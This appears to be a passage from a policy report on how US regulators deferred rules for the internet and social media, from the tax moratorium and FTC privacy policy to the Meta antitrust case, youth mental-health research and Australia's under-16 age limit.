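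Ten senators, five from each party, later introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Its sponsors want people harmed online to be able to sue, according to *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Senator Dick Durbin's office. In March 2026, a Senate committee held a hearing on possible changes to the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026).

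In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about social media addiction that Meta could not immediately appeal a lower court's decision to deny it Section 230 protection. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court reasoned that the law can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services of every size will now find it harder to end such lawsuits early. A small website may not be able to afford a long case, even if it would eventually win.

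### The tax moratorium

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 was a much clearer deferral. For three years from that October, it barred state and local governments from introducing taxes on internet access, meaning the monthly bill from an internet provider. It also barred taxes that singled out online commerce or taxed the same sale in more than one state. The Clinton administration had worried that uncertain and inconsistent local taxes would stifle the new market. Thirteen states that already taxed access could continue. According to Mondaq's *President Obama Signs Legislation Making Internet Tax Freedom Act Permanent*, this was meant to give them time to revise their tax laws.

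The act set an end date and created an Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce to conduct a study. But the commission reported in 2000 without the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations on the main disputes. Congress then extended the moratorium eight times before making it permanent, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) records.

| Year of law | New end date | Main changes |
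|---|---|---|
| 2001 | November 2003 | None |
| 2004 | November 2007 | Covered DSL, a form of broadband; let states tax internet phone calls; ordered a study |
| 2007 | November 2014 | Ended the exemption for states that had repealed their access taxes |
| 2014 (two laws) | December 2014, then October 2015 | None |
| 2015 (three laws) | 11 December 2015, 22 December 2015, then October 2016 | None |
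| 2016 | None (permanent) | Remaining state taxes to end by mid-2020 |

The moratorium expired twice. It lapsed in October 2001, and Congress renewed it in late November. It lapsed again in November 2003, and Congress did not renew it until late 2004, when it backdated the new law to cover the gap. A sunset clause is supposed to make supporters win the case for a law again, but this one only interrupted the moratorium.

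The study Congress ordered in 2004 gave little support to the idea that the moratorium was getting people online. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2006 that it had found no statistically significant effect of state taxes on internet access on broadband adoption at the usual level. It found a weak sign of an effect at a looser standard, but other differences between the states could have caused it. In a 2013 survey of people who did not use the internet, only about 6 per cent gave cost as the reason.

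The case for the temporary tax break in 1998 was probably stronger than the case for making it permanent in 2016. One argument for subsidizing internet access is that each new user benefits the people already online, who gain someone to write to or trade with, but doesn't consider this when deciding whether to pay for a connection. The Congressional Research Service notes that scholars expected this extra benefit to shrink as the network grew. Most of the money also went to people who would have bought internet access anyway.

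States' losses from the ban are uncertain. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposed the ban, estimated that it kept states from collecting up to $6.5 billion a year, and later raised the estimate to $7 billion. The Center assumed that every state and city would have applied its sales tax to internet access. Several states had voluntarily dropped such taxes, and California passed its own ban in 1999, so the real loss was probably much smaller. The seven states that still taxed access together collected about $563 million a year.

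### How the exemption became permanent

The 1997 framework proposed a ban on internet tariffs and urged countries to adopt it "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". Tax exemptions also create vested interests. By 2016, most American households had internet bills without sales tax, and ending the moratorium would have looked to them like a new tax. Lake Tahoe News (2016) attributes the permanent ban on such taxes to a popular feeling that the internet should be free and to Republican opposition to most taxes. The Senate passed the ban by 75 votes to 20, and 26 Democrats voted in favour.

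Internet providers had their own reasons to support it. The United States has between 7,600 and 14,500 state and local tax jurisdictions, and a large provider would have had to keep track of the rules in many of them.

Meanwhile, the opposition shrank. Of the thirteen states that taxed access in 1998, only seven still did by 2016, and those seven had the most money at stake. After 2007, a state that had dropped its tax could not bring it back, so each repeal permanently reduced the number of states with revenue to defend. The states outside the original thirteen had never collected the tax and had no revenue from it to lose. The National Governors Association complained about federal interference in state taxation, but that was harder to explain than a higher monthly bill.

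Congress also stopped treating renewal as a separate decision. All five extensions in 2014 and 2015 were part of spending laws, and one lasted only eleven days. Taxgirl's *Congress Makes Internet Access Tax Ban Permanent* (2016) notes that the permanent version was a few lines in a large trade bill. A member who thought the exemption had outlived its purpose would have had to vote against the whole bill.

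The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should End, Not Extend, the Ban on State and Local Taxation* argued that states should decide whether to tax internet access. A shorter article from the center, *No Justification for Permanently Banning Sales Taxes on Internet Access Charges*, added that even if Congress would not let the ban lapse, it had no good reason to make it permanent. Another temporary extension would have been a reasonable compromise, because it would at least have kept the question open.

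Voters may simply have preferred untaxed internet access, and the revenue was small compared with state budgets, so it would be unfair to call the result a trick by industry. But the history suggests that any temporary ban on state rules, including those proposed for AI, may be hard to end, because people get used to the exemption and states have little chance to show how an alternative would work.

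### Untaxed online shopping, from Quill to Wayfair

A 1992 Supreme Court ruling, *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota*, let online shops sell goods without collecting sales tax, though many people blamed the Internet Tax Freedom Act. The case involved a mail-order company that sold office supplies. The court held that a state could not make a retailer collect tax unless the retailer had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. Customers were supposed to pay the equivalent tax themselves, but few did.

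The two policies overlapped slightly. The 1998 act said that some uses of out-of-state computer servers would not count as a connection with a state. Some retailers with physical stores set up separate online subsidiaries and used these provisions to argue that the subsidiaries did not have to collect tax.

The *Quill* rule wasn't designed for the internet, so it wasn't originally a decision to defer regulation. But the court had said Congress could change the rule, and Congress left it in place for 26 years. In 2013 the Senate passed a bill that would have let states require large online sellers to collect tax, but the House never voted on it.

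*In a World Without Borders* (Goolsbee 2000) used data on about 25,000 internet users and found that people in places with high sales taxes were more likely to buy online. Goolsbee estimated that applying existing sales taxes to online purchases could reduce the number of online buyers by up to 24 per cent. The estimate was for an early market in which most people had never bought anything online.

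*Sales Taxes and Internet Commerce* (Einav, Knoepfle and colleagues, 2014) examined purchases on eBay and found that when a state's sales tax was one percentage point higher, its residents bought almost 2 per cent more online, but 3 to 4 per cent less from online sellers in their own state, who had to charge the tax. Shoppers were avoiding tax as well as looking for convenience.

The best evidence on Amazon comes from states that made it start collecting sales tax before the Supreme Court overturned its earlier ruling. In *Can Taxes Shape an Industry?*, Baugh, Ben-David and Park (2018) found that households in these states cut their Amazon purchases by 9.4 per cent, and by considerably more for expensive items. In an earlier version of the study, they found that spending at local shops rose by only about 2 per cent, while spending on competing retailers' websites rose by a much larger percentage.

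A fall of 9.4 per cent was less than a year's growth for Amazon at the time. The tax gap therefore directly explains only a small part of the company's size and of the decline of local shops. It may have mattered more in the early years, when online retailers were small and had thin margins. It also gave them a reason to keep warehouses out of states with many customers, an effect these studies of purchases don't measure.

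In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court overruled *Quill* by five votes to four, allowing states to require remote sellers to collect sales tax. The South Dakota law at issue exempted sellers with little business in the state. By then software had made it easier to work out thousands of local tax rates, and Amazon was already collecting tax in every state that had a sales tax. The GAO had estimated that states could gain $8 billion to $13 billion a year if they had full authority to require collection on remote sales. Late correction worked fairly well, since online commerce kept growing after the change, but it did not help shops that had already closed while competing against rivals that did not collect sales tax.

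### Privacy by self-regulation

The 1997 framework said that if private efforts failed to protect privacy, "we will reevaluate this policy". Checking whether they had failed was mainly the job of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which had been studying online privacy since 1995.

In June 1998, the FTC reported on a survey of more than 1,400 websites. In the sample representing all US commercial sites, 92 per cent collected personal information but only 14 per cent disclosed anything about what they did with it. The commission asked Congress for a law to protect children, which passed that year, but deferred its recommendation for everyone else. In July, the FTC (1998) told Congress that effective self-regulation had "yet to emerge" and presented a model for legislation. It wanted to give industry more time, but said that new powers might be necessary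 unless companies showed they had broad and effective self-regulatory programmes.

This deferral was well designed because the FTC had said what evidence would change its mind and kept looking for it. A 1999 survey by Mary Culnan of Georgetown University found that many more sites now disclosed something about their privacy practices, but only 10 per cent touched on all four of the FTC's privacy principles. These were notice of what a company collects, choice about further uses, access to one's own data, and security. A majority of the commissioners decided to wait again.

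In early 2000, the FTC carried out another survey, with results that appear in the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000).

| | Random sample of 335 busy sites | 91 of the 100 busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Collected personal identifying information | 97% | 99% |
| Posted at least one privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| Met the standards for notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Followed all four principles, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
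| Displayed a seal from a self-regulation scheme | 8% | 45% |

The rise in the share of sites making disclosures, from 14 to 88 per cent, exaggerates the progress, because the 1998 sample represented all commercial sites and the 2000 sample came from a list of the busiest ones. Disclosure was also the easiest thing to improve, since a company could write a privacy notice without changing how it used people's data.

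In May 2000, the commission voted 3–2 to publish a report asking Congress for a law based on the four principles. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and the change of policy unwarranted. The majority's position was more consistent with the commission's earlier statements. The commission had given industry two years to meet a condition, measured the results and found that industry had not met it.

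Congress had not passed the law when Timothy Muris became FTC chairman in 2001, and that October he announced that the agency would not seek new legislation for now. Muris (2001), in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, accepted that such a law might increase confidence and avoid a patchwork of state rules, but he said it was too soon to know whether anyone could write a workable one. A recent law had required banks to send privacy notices, which produced a mass of paper that hardly anyone could understand. He also thought it odd to regulate websites but not shops, and he wanted better data on costs, particularly now that the internet was growing more slowly.

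These were serious objections. The FTC's proposal relied heavily on notice and choice, and the bank notices were good evidence that people don't read privacy notices. In exchange, Muris promised a 50 per cent increase in the FTC's resources for privacy and a national list of people who did not want calls from telemarketers (FTC 2001). The list opened in 2003 and became very popular.

But the new deferral was weaker than the old one. Muris said the need for more laws "requires further study", without saying what finding would settle the question or when he would return to it. More enforcement could not make up for the lack of new laws, because the FTC generally had no power to make companies adopt a privacy policy. It could punish a company for breaking a promise, so a company could reduce its risk by promising less. Anthony (2001), in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commission's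 Privacy Agenda*, supported the extra enforcement but said Muris had not made the case for abandoning legislation, because the private sector as a whole was still failing to regulate itself.

By 2018, Congress had still not passed a general online privacy law. US spending on internet advertising, much of which relied on personal data, had grown from $4.6 billion in 1999 to more than $100 billion a year. In 2000, such a law would have applied to companies that were still working out how to make money, but by 2018 it would have threatened the main income of some of the world's most valuable companies, which could afford to oppose it.

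The harm to users is much harder to measure than the cost of untaxed shopping. People seldom know which company leaked or sold their data, so they can't connect a later fraud to it. The FTC's 2000 report cited estimates that privacy worries had cost online shops as much as $2.8 billion in sales in 1999 and could cost them up to $18 billion by 2002. These estimates are weak evidence that deferral held back commerce, because they relied on survey answers and online shopping grew quickly without the law.

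### Did light rules build the American industry?

Europe took a different approach to privacy. In October 1995, the European Union adopted a data protection directive that gave people rights over information about them and restricted transfers of that information to countries without adequate protection. Member states had three years to put it into national law. American companies still came to dominate much of the internet in Europe as well as at home, and many people have concluded that regulation held Europe back.

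In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), the legal scholar Anupam Chander attributes Silicon Valley's success to American law. He says courts and legislators protected internet companies from liability for their users, from copyright claims and from strict privacy rules, while Europe and Asia exposed their companies to more legal risk. The argument is plausible for businesses that depend on users' posts or on targeted advertising. A small company with a million users can't check everything they write, and investors may avoid it if one lawsuit could bankrupt it.

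*Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) provides direct evidence that privacy rules made advertising less effective. It used surveys of 3.3 million people, some of whom had been randomly chosen to see a particular banner advertisement. From 2002, European countries introduced stricter rules under a second privacy directive. The advertisements' effect on whether people said they intended to buy the product then fell by about 65 per cent compared with other countries. That would be a serious loss for a website funded by advertising, though the study did not measure sales, investment or the number of new companies.

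Research on how privacy law affects investment mostly concerns the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018 and is stricter than the 1995 directive. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found that venture capital deals for EU technology companies fell after that compared with those in the United States. This supports the view that privacy rules can discourage new companies. But the study covers only the first months after a large change, when investors were still unsure what the law required, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the milder directive over two decades.

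The timing weakens the strongest version of Chander's argument. Amazon, Yahoo and eBay all started in 1994 or 1995, before Section 230, the 1997 framework or the tax moratorium. American companies already led the world in software, microprocessors and network equipment. The United States also had far more venture capital and a large market with one main language. People then connected by phone, and local calls in the United States usually had no per-minute charge, while many Europeans paid for every minute online.

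The legal contrast was also smaller than it looks. In 2000, the EU adopted its own protection for companies that host other people's material, although a company could lose it by failing to act on material it knew was illegal. Enforcement of the privacy directive was patchy. China also built several large internet companies under strict censorship, with the help of barriers to foreign competitors, so light regulation is not the only way to get such companies.

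No one can credibly put a percentage on regulation's share of the gap, because no one can observe how American companies would have grown under European rules in the 1990s. Most likely, light rules helped them grow, especially those that relied on advertising and users' posts, but most of their lead had other causes. Of the three policies, protection from liability probably mattered most. The access-tax moratorium had little measurable effect on whether people went online. Weak privacy rules made advertising more profitable, but American companies could operate under stronger ones. From 2000, those that wanted to bring personal data from Europe to the United States could promise to follow EU-approved principles. Many did, which gave their European customers protections that US law did not require them to offer Americans.

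## Social media, 2006 to 2026

Facebook started at Harvard in 2004 and opened to the general public in 2006. By the end of 2011, almost 850 million people used it every month. Over the next decade, US officials postponed decisions about competition and the protection of children on social media. Regulators let Facebook buy two younger rivals and did not sue to undo the purchases until 2020. Congress relied on a 1998 privacy law to protect children on services that did not exist when the law passed.

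The merger decisions were permissive deferrals. Congress's inaction on children's mental health was at first closer to neglect, because few members considered a rule before the late 2010s, and became deferral once they had bills to vote on. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House let it lapse without a vote.

### How Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp

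In April 2012, Facebook agreed to pay about $1 billion for Instagram, a photo-sharing app that was eighteen months old and had no revenue. The FTC, which enforces competition law, investigated the deal and voted 5–0 that August to close the case without taking action.

The FTC let Facebook's acquisition of Instagram go ahead in 2012 without formally approving it. US agencies decide whether to challenge a merger and don't have to certify that it is lawful. According to Mallesons' *Federal Trade Commission allows Facebook's Instagram acquisition to go ahead* (2012), the FTC told the companies that no further action was warranted "at this time", and that closing the case did not mean there had been no violation. Formally, the agency could still challenge the acquisition later.

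In 2014, Facebook announced that it was buying the messaging service WhatsApp. That April, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau warned both companies that they could be breaking the law if WhatsApp abandoned its privacy promises to users. Lincoln Daily News (2014) noted that her letter did not discuss competition, but Facebook announced that the FTC had completed its review and cleared the deal.

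The FTC had reason for restraint in 2012, because to block Facebook's purchase of Instagram it would have had to persuade a judge that a small app with no income was likely to become a serious rival. This was the prediction problem in Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to control. Instagram's importance became obvious only after Facebook had owned it for years.

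### The case against Meta

In December 2020, the FTC sued Facebook (now Meta). The agency claimed that the company had illegally kept a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning services for sharing with friends and family, by buying rivals that threatened it. Forty-six states filed a similar case the same day.

The states lost first, in June 2021, when Judge James Boasberg dismissed their case because they had sued too long after the purchases. An appeals court agreed in 2023. Both courts applied laches, a rule that bars claims when the claimant's unreasonable delay has harmed the other side. Laches doesn't normally bind the federal government, so the FTC's case continued to a trial of more than six weeks in 2025.

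Boasberg ruled for Meta that November in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). His opinion first addresses when a violation must occur. The FTC had sued under a provision that lets it seek a court order when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg read the present tense strictly, so the FTC had to prove that Meta had monopoly power at the time of the decision. The agency argued that a past violation was enough if it was still damaging competition. Boasberg answered that such a rule might be sensible, but Congress had not enacted it.

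Boasberg then had to decide who Meta's competitors were. The FTC's market contained Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a minor service called MeWe. That definition might once have made sense, but by 2025 Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent most of their time on the two apps watching videos that an algorithm had picked, largely from strangers. TikTok had introduced this format to the United States in 2018, and Meta copied it in 2020 with its Reels feature. Boasberg therefore added TikTok and YouTube to the market.

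With both TikTok and YouTube included in the market, Meta had about 30 per cent of the time people spent there, far too little for a monopoly. Without YouTube, its share was 54 per cent, down from 58 per cent in 2022. Courts have generally wanted a share of at least 65 per cent before finding a monopoly.

The opinion does not decide whether Meta had a monopoly in 2012 or 2016, or whether the purchases were illegal when Meta made them. Under Boasberg's reading of the law, the answers would not have mattered. The FTC had lost this remedy because the market changed while the agency waited, and Meta itself caused some of the change. Boasberg's 2021 and 2022 opinions on whether to dismiss the case had not mentioned TikTok.

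The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Meta, points out that the FTC can also bring a case before its own administrative court, under an older provision that covers companies that have broken the law in the past. So the delay did not remove every remedy, but any break-up would now have to separate businesses that have been under the same management for more than a decade.

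### Did competition make the lawsuit unnecessary?

The Chamber makes the case that the outcome was a success. It argues that if a company's monopoly power has gone by the time of trial, that is competition at work. It also argues that companies hire and invest on the assumption that completed deals are final, and that a break-up in 2026 would respond to conditions that no longer exist.

Much of Boasberg's evidence supports this. By early 2025, more than 170 million Americans were using TikTok each month. Meta responded by changing its products. When it withheld Reels from a randomly chosen group of Instagram users, those who had the feature spent almost 50 per cent more time on the app. Boasberg did not believe that users would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years earlier. A regulator that had broken up Meta in 2018 might have spent years restoring competition in a kind of social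 network that people were already using less.

TikTok's arrival doesn't show that letting Facebook buy its rivals was harmless. TikTok would presumably have come to the United States anyway, so the useful comparison is with a market that had both TikTok and an independent Instagram. Judge Boasberg accepted that Meta's apps could have improved and still be worse than they would have been with more competition, but he called direct proof of this "elusive". Six years also passed between the Instagram deal and TikTok's American launch, and he wrote little in his ruling about what users or advertisers lost in that time.

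Economists supporting the FTC think the court also misread the evidence. *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026) argues that the court committed the "cellophane fallacy", named after a 1956 case about DuPont's cellophane. A monopolist raises its price until any further increase would drive away too many customers. At that price, customers will switch if the product gets any worse or more expensive, so the company appears to face strong competition. To avoid this mistake, a court has to ask what customers would do at the lower price competition would have produced.

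Meta's apps are free, so the equivalent of a high price is a worse product, for example one with more advertisements. In one experiment, Facebook users who saw no advertisements spent only 7 per cent more time on it. Boasberg concluded that people don't mind the advertisements much. The economists reply that Meta could therefore show plenty of them without losing many users, as one would expect of a company with market power. They also warn that a monopolist could prolong a lawsuit until its market has changed, and collect monopoly profits in the meantime. The Chamber answers that the FTC could have asked for temporary orders or a faster timetable, though these would have done nothing about the eight years before 2020.

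The FTC announced its appeal of Meta's win in the monopoly case in January 2026. A spokesman said that Meta's market power had been "on full display for everyone to see in 2020" (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). In its opening brief in May, the agency argued that no other court had required it to prove a violation as of the date of the decision (MLex, *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta*, 2026). More than two dozen state attorneys general supported the appeal (Perlman, *States Back FTC's DC Circ. Appeal In Meta Monopoly Case*, 2026). In October, the FTC was still asking the appeals court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

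If the FTC wins its argument on timing, its delay will matter much less, because a court could assess the market as it was in 2020. The agency would still have to explain what breaking up Meta would achieve now.

### The age line of 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Lawmakers had discussed some protection for teenagers up to 16. Civil liberties groups objected that teenagers sometimes need information they would not want their parents to know about, such as information on abuse or contraception, and the final law covered only children under 13.

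The law was about data collection, and Congress did not choose 13 as the age at which social media becomes safe. But getting parents' consent was expensive, so most social networks set 13 as the minimum age for joining. A service was responsible only if it was aimed at children or its operator actually knew that a user was under 13. This gave companies a reason not to check ages carefully, and most asked for a date of birth without verifying it.

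Children lied about their age to join Facebook, often with their parents' help. In 2011, danah boyd and colleagues surveyed about a thousand American parents. Just over half of those with a 12-year-old said the child had a Facebook account, and most of these parents had helped set it up.

### What studies of mental health found

In 2011, 36 per cent of American high school girls said in a government survey that they had felt persistently sad or hopeless during the previous year. By 2021, the figure was 57 per cent. Smartphones and social media spread over the same period, but other things changed too, and the pandemic disrupted the last two years. The timing alone doesn't show whether social media was a cause.

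The best natural experiment comes from Facebook's first two years, when it opened to one group of colleges after another. In a study published in 2022, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin matched the opening dates with a health survey that many colleges already ran. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access to Facebook with the change at colleges that did not yet have it. This comparison removes the effects of fixed differences between colleges and of any trend that affected all of them. It would still mislead if something else had harmed students at the same colleges at the same times, which seems unlikely.

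Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook before the 2018 US elections, and a larger team including Allcott, working with Meta, did the same with Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Because the researchers assigned participants at random, these experiments are strong evidence about the people who took part, all of whom were adults.

Most research on adolescents is correlational. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three large surveys from Britain and the United States to see how strongly the use of digital technology in general was correlated with well-being. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people ordinarily differ.

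| Study | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braghieri, Levy and Makarin | Students at 775 US colleges, 2004–06 | Before and after Facebook arrived | Mental health worse by 0.085 SD |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2018 | About 2,700 adult Facebook users | Four weeks off Facebook | Well-being better by 0.09 SD |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | About 35,000 adult users | Six weeks off one app | Emotional state better by 0.06 SD (Facebook) or 0.04 SD (Instagram) |
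| Orben and Przybylski | About 355,000 adolescents | Heavier and lighter users of technology | At most 0.4% of the variation in well-being |

These effects are small for an average person but could matter across a population. Suppose symptoms follow a bell curve and 10 per cent of students are above a threshold for serious trouble. If everyone's symptoms worsen by 0.085 standard deviations, about 11.6 per cent will be above it, or roughly 16,000 more students per million. Braghieri and his co-authors estimate that the effect is about a fifth as large as that of losing a job.

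The correlational result is close to the experimental ones, though people often quote it as proof that social media hardly matters. Technology use explains 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Someone whose technology use is one SD above average would be expected to have well-being about 0.06 SD below average. The disagreement is mostly about how to interpret such numbers and whether they reflect cause and effect.

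None of these studies measures how today's social media affects children over several years, which is what most parents want to know. The college study covers young adults who used Facebook on computers, before it had videos or algorithmic recommendations. The experiments lasted only weeks, and people who agree to give up an app for money may differ from people who wouldn't. Leaving also had a drawback in the 2018 experiment, because participants learned less about the news.

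In December 2023, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published a review of research on social media and adolescent health. Their committee concluded that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. It found signs of both harm and benefit for particular groups, and asked for better access to companies' data. Seven months earlier, the US Surgeon General had reviewed much the same research and warned that nobody could conclude that social media was safe enough for children. The two statements are compatible because the same evidence can be too weak to prove either harm or safety.

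### Haidt and his critics

The best-known argument for action is Jonathan Haidt's 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*. Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues that smartphones and social media replaced sleep, play and time with friends in the early 2010s, and that this was a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety. He wants children to stay off social media until 16.

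Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote in a *Nature* review that the science did not support the book's central claim. Hundreds of researchers, including Odgers, had looked for large effects and found small or mixed ones. Studies that followed the same adolescents over time often suggested that those who already had mental health problems went on to use social media more. She worried that blaming phones would distract governments from causes such as poverty, violence and poor access to treatment.

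Haidt has two main replies. The first is that surveys that combine every kind of screen use, and boys with girls, obscure a stronger association between social media and depression in girls. The second is that studies of individuals can miss an effect on the group. A girl who gives up Instagram while all her friends stay on it may be lonelier, even if the whole class would be happier without it.

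Some evidence supports this second reply. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59, but students would pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, leave together. Many used TikTok because other people did, even though they wished it did not exist. If so, the experiments in the table could understate the effect of a collective change, though this doesn't prove that such a change would improve anyone's mental health.

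Odgers has the stronger argument about what researchers have proved. The rise in depression is much larger than any measured effect can comfortably explain, and the group effect that might explain the rest is mostly untested. But Haidt's case for acting doesn't need that level of proof, because he argues that keeping 14-year-olds off Instagram would do little harm if he turns out to be wrong. Whether that is true depends on how many adolescents rely on these services for support they can't find nearby, which is also poorly measured.

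### Why waiting produced so little evidence

Governments should have learned a great deal from twenty years of social media use, but the chance that use reveals harm (s in the worked example) stayed low for two reasons.

Researchers outside the companies soon had no suitable group to compare users with. Braghieri and his co-authors could do their study only because Facebook had opened to colleges in stages and a suitable survey already existed. From September 2006, anyone aged 13 or over could join Facebook. By 2022, according to the Pew Research Center, 95 per cent of American teenagers used YouTube and two-thirds used TikTok. The few who used neither were unusual in other ways, so differences between them and users could not be attributed to social media alone.

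If companies had enforced the age limit, researchers could have studied social media's effects by comparing children just under 13 with children just over, who are otherwise nearly identical. But so many 12-year-olds were already on Facebook that the comparison was of little use.

Unlike outside researchers, the companies could easily create a comparison group when they wanted one, as the evidence in the Meta trial shows. Facebook withheld Reels and advertisements from some users. It also showed some users a fifth more friends' posts and others a fifth fewer, and found that time on the app hardly changed. These tests mostly measured what people did on the app. Asking teenagers about sleep or depression in a similar test would have produced far better evidence than almost anything outside researchers had.

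Meta did some research of this kind. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal slides. According to one, Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. In November 2025, court filings described an internal study from 2020 in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project, and says it did so because the method was flawed. An independent team with the same data could have checked whether it was.

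Governments could have required access to platforms' data much earlier without restricting anyone's use of social media. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires it, and approved researchers have been able to apply for data from large platforms since October 2025. In the United States, most of the evidence from inside the companies has come from leaks and lawsuits. The District of Columbia's highest court recently left in place orders for Meta to disclose communications about its research on young users' well-being, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*.

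### Australia's minimum age of 16

On 10 December 2025, Australia became the first country to enforce a national minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. The law requires large platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep younger children from having accounts. It sets fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies that don't comply, and no penalties for children or parents.

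In January, the government announced that platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts, but this was a poor measure of how many children had left. Researchers led by the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and again three months afterwards. More than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two-thirds had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or provide a photo. Between 15 and 19 per cent said they had used a fake account, and on some platforms as many as 29 per cent said they had used someone else's.

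Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. If use would otherwise have risen in the younger groups too, the law may have had slightly more effect than the raw figures show, but with so few participants this is only a guess.

eSafety, the Australian regulator, found much the same in a larger study. It surveyed more than 4,000 people as part of a two-year evaluation, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). More than eight in ten of the young people were still on social media after three months. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often in March as before the ban, and that parents knew less about what their children were doing. The regulator blamed companies for weak age checks.

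The fall in parents' awareness fits one of the critics' warnings. In October 2024, more than 140 academics and other experts told the prime minister that a ban was too blunt. They feared that it would give companies less reason to make their services safe for children, who would use them anyway. A child using a hidden account may also be less willing to tell a parent about a threatening message. Others object that checking children's ages requires checking everyone's, and that isolated young people, such as gay teenagers in small towns, may lose a source of support.

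Regulators elsewhere had worried that children would move to AI chatbots, but the eSafety study found no statistically significant change in children's use of them, according to Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*. This is weak reassurance, since most children had not left the original platforms.

iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government answered critics by comparing the law with a minimum drinking age. Many teenagers drink, but few people conclude that shops should sell them alcohol. The comparison is partly fair, but a drinking age clearly reduces drinking, and Australia's law had yet to show a similar effect on social media use. A better defence is that three months is too soon to judge the law. Teenagers who already have accounts and friends online have the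 strongest reason to evade it. A child who was nine when it took effect may never join, particularly if classmates don't either. The Newcastle researchers also say the full effect could take years to appear.

The early results provide evidence about enforcement but very little about mental health. If 85 per cent of children keep using social media as before, children's average mental health would barely change even if social media were doing serious damage. The results also show the effect of entrenchment. A minimum age of 16 set in 2008 would have applied to services that most children had not yet joined, whereas by 2025 it meant removing millions of accounts that users wanted to keep.

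Other governments have gone ahead without waiting for Australia's evaluation. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar laws, Xinhua reports. France's National Assembly voted in January 2026 for a minimum age of 15. In the United States, the Constitution's protection of free speech makes such laws harder to defend. Federal judges have struck down parental-consent laws in Arkansas and Ohio. In November 2025, however, an appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14 while a challenge continued.

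If countries introduced their limits at different times, researchers would have the kind of staggered comparison that Facebook's college launch provided by accident. They would need comparable surveys from each country before its limits took effect, and companies would have to enforce the limits well enough to make a difference.

### The 2026 jury trials

Americans who say that social media harmed them have also sued the companies. They argue that the companies designed their products negligently, with features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and frequent notifications that keep children using them compulsively. Because of Section 230, they have mostly avoided suing over what other users posted.

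The first of these cases to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old Californian known in court as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. TikTok and Snap settled before trial. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent. The day before, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta misled the state's consumers about how safe its services were for children, and imposed $375 million in penalties. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, said they would appeal.

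The payments are small for companies of this size. Meta took in $161 billion from advertising in 2024, so its share of the Los Angeles award equaled less than fifteen minutes of that revenue, and the New Mexico penalty less than a day. But thousands of families, school districts and states have brought similar claims, and many such verdicts would be much harder to absorb.

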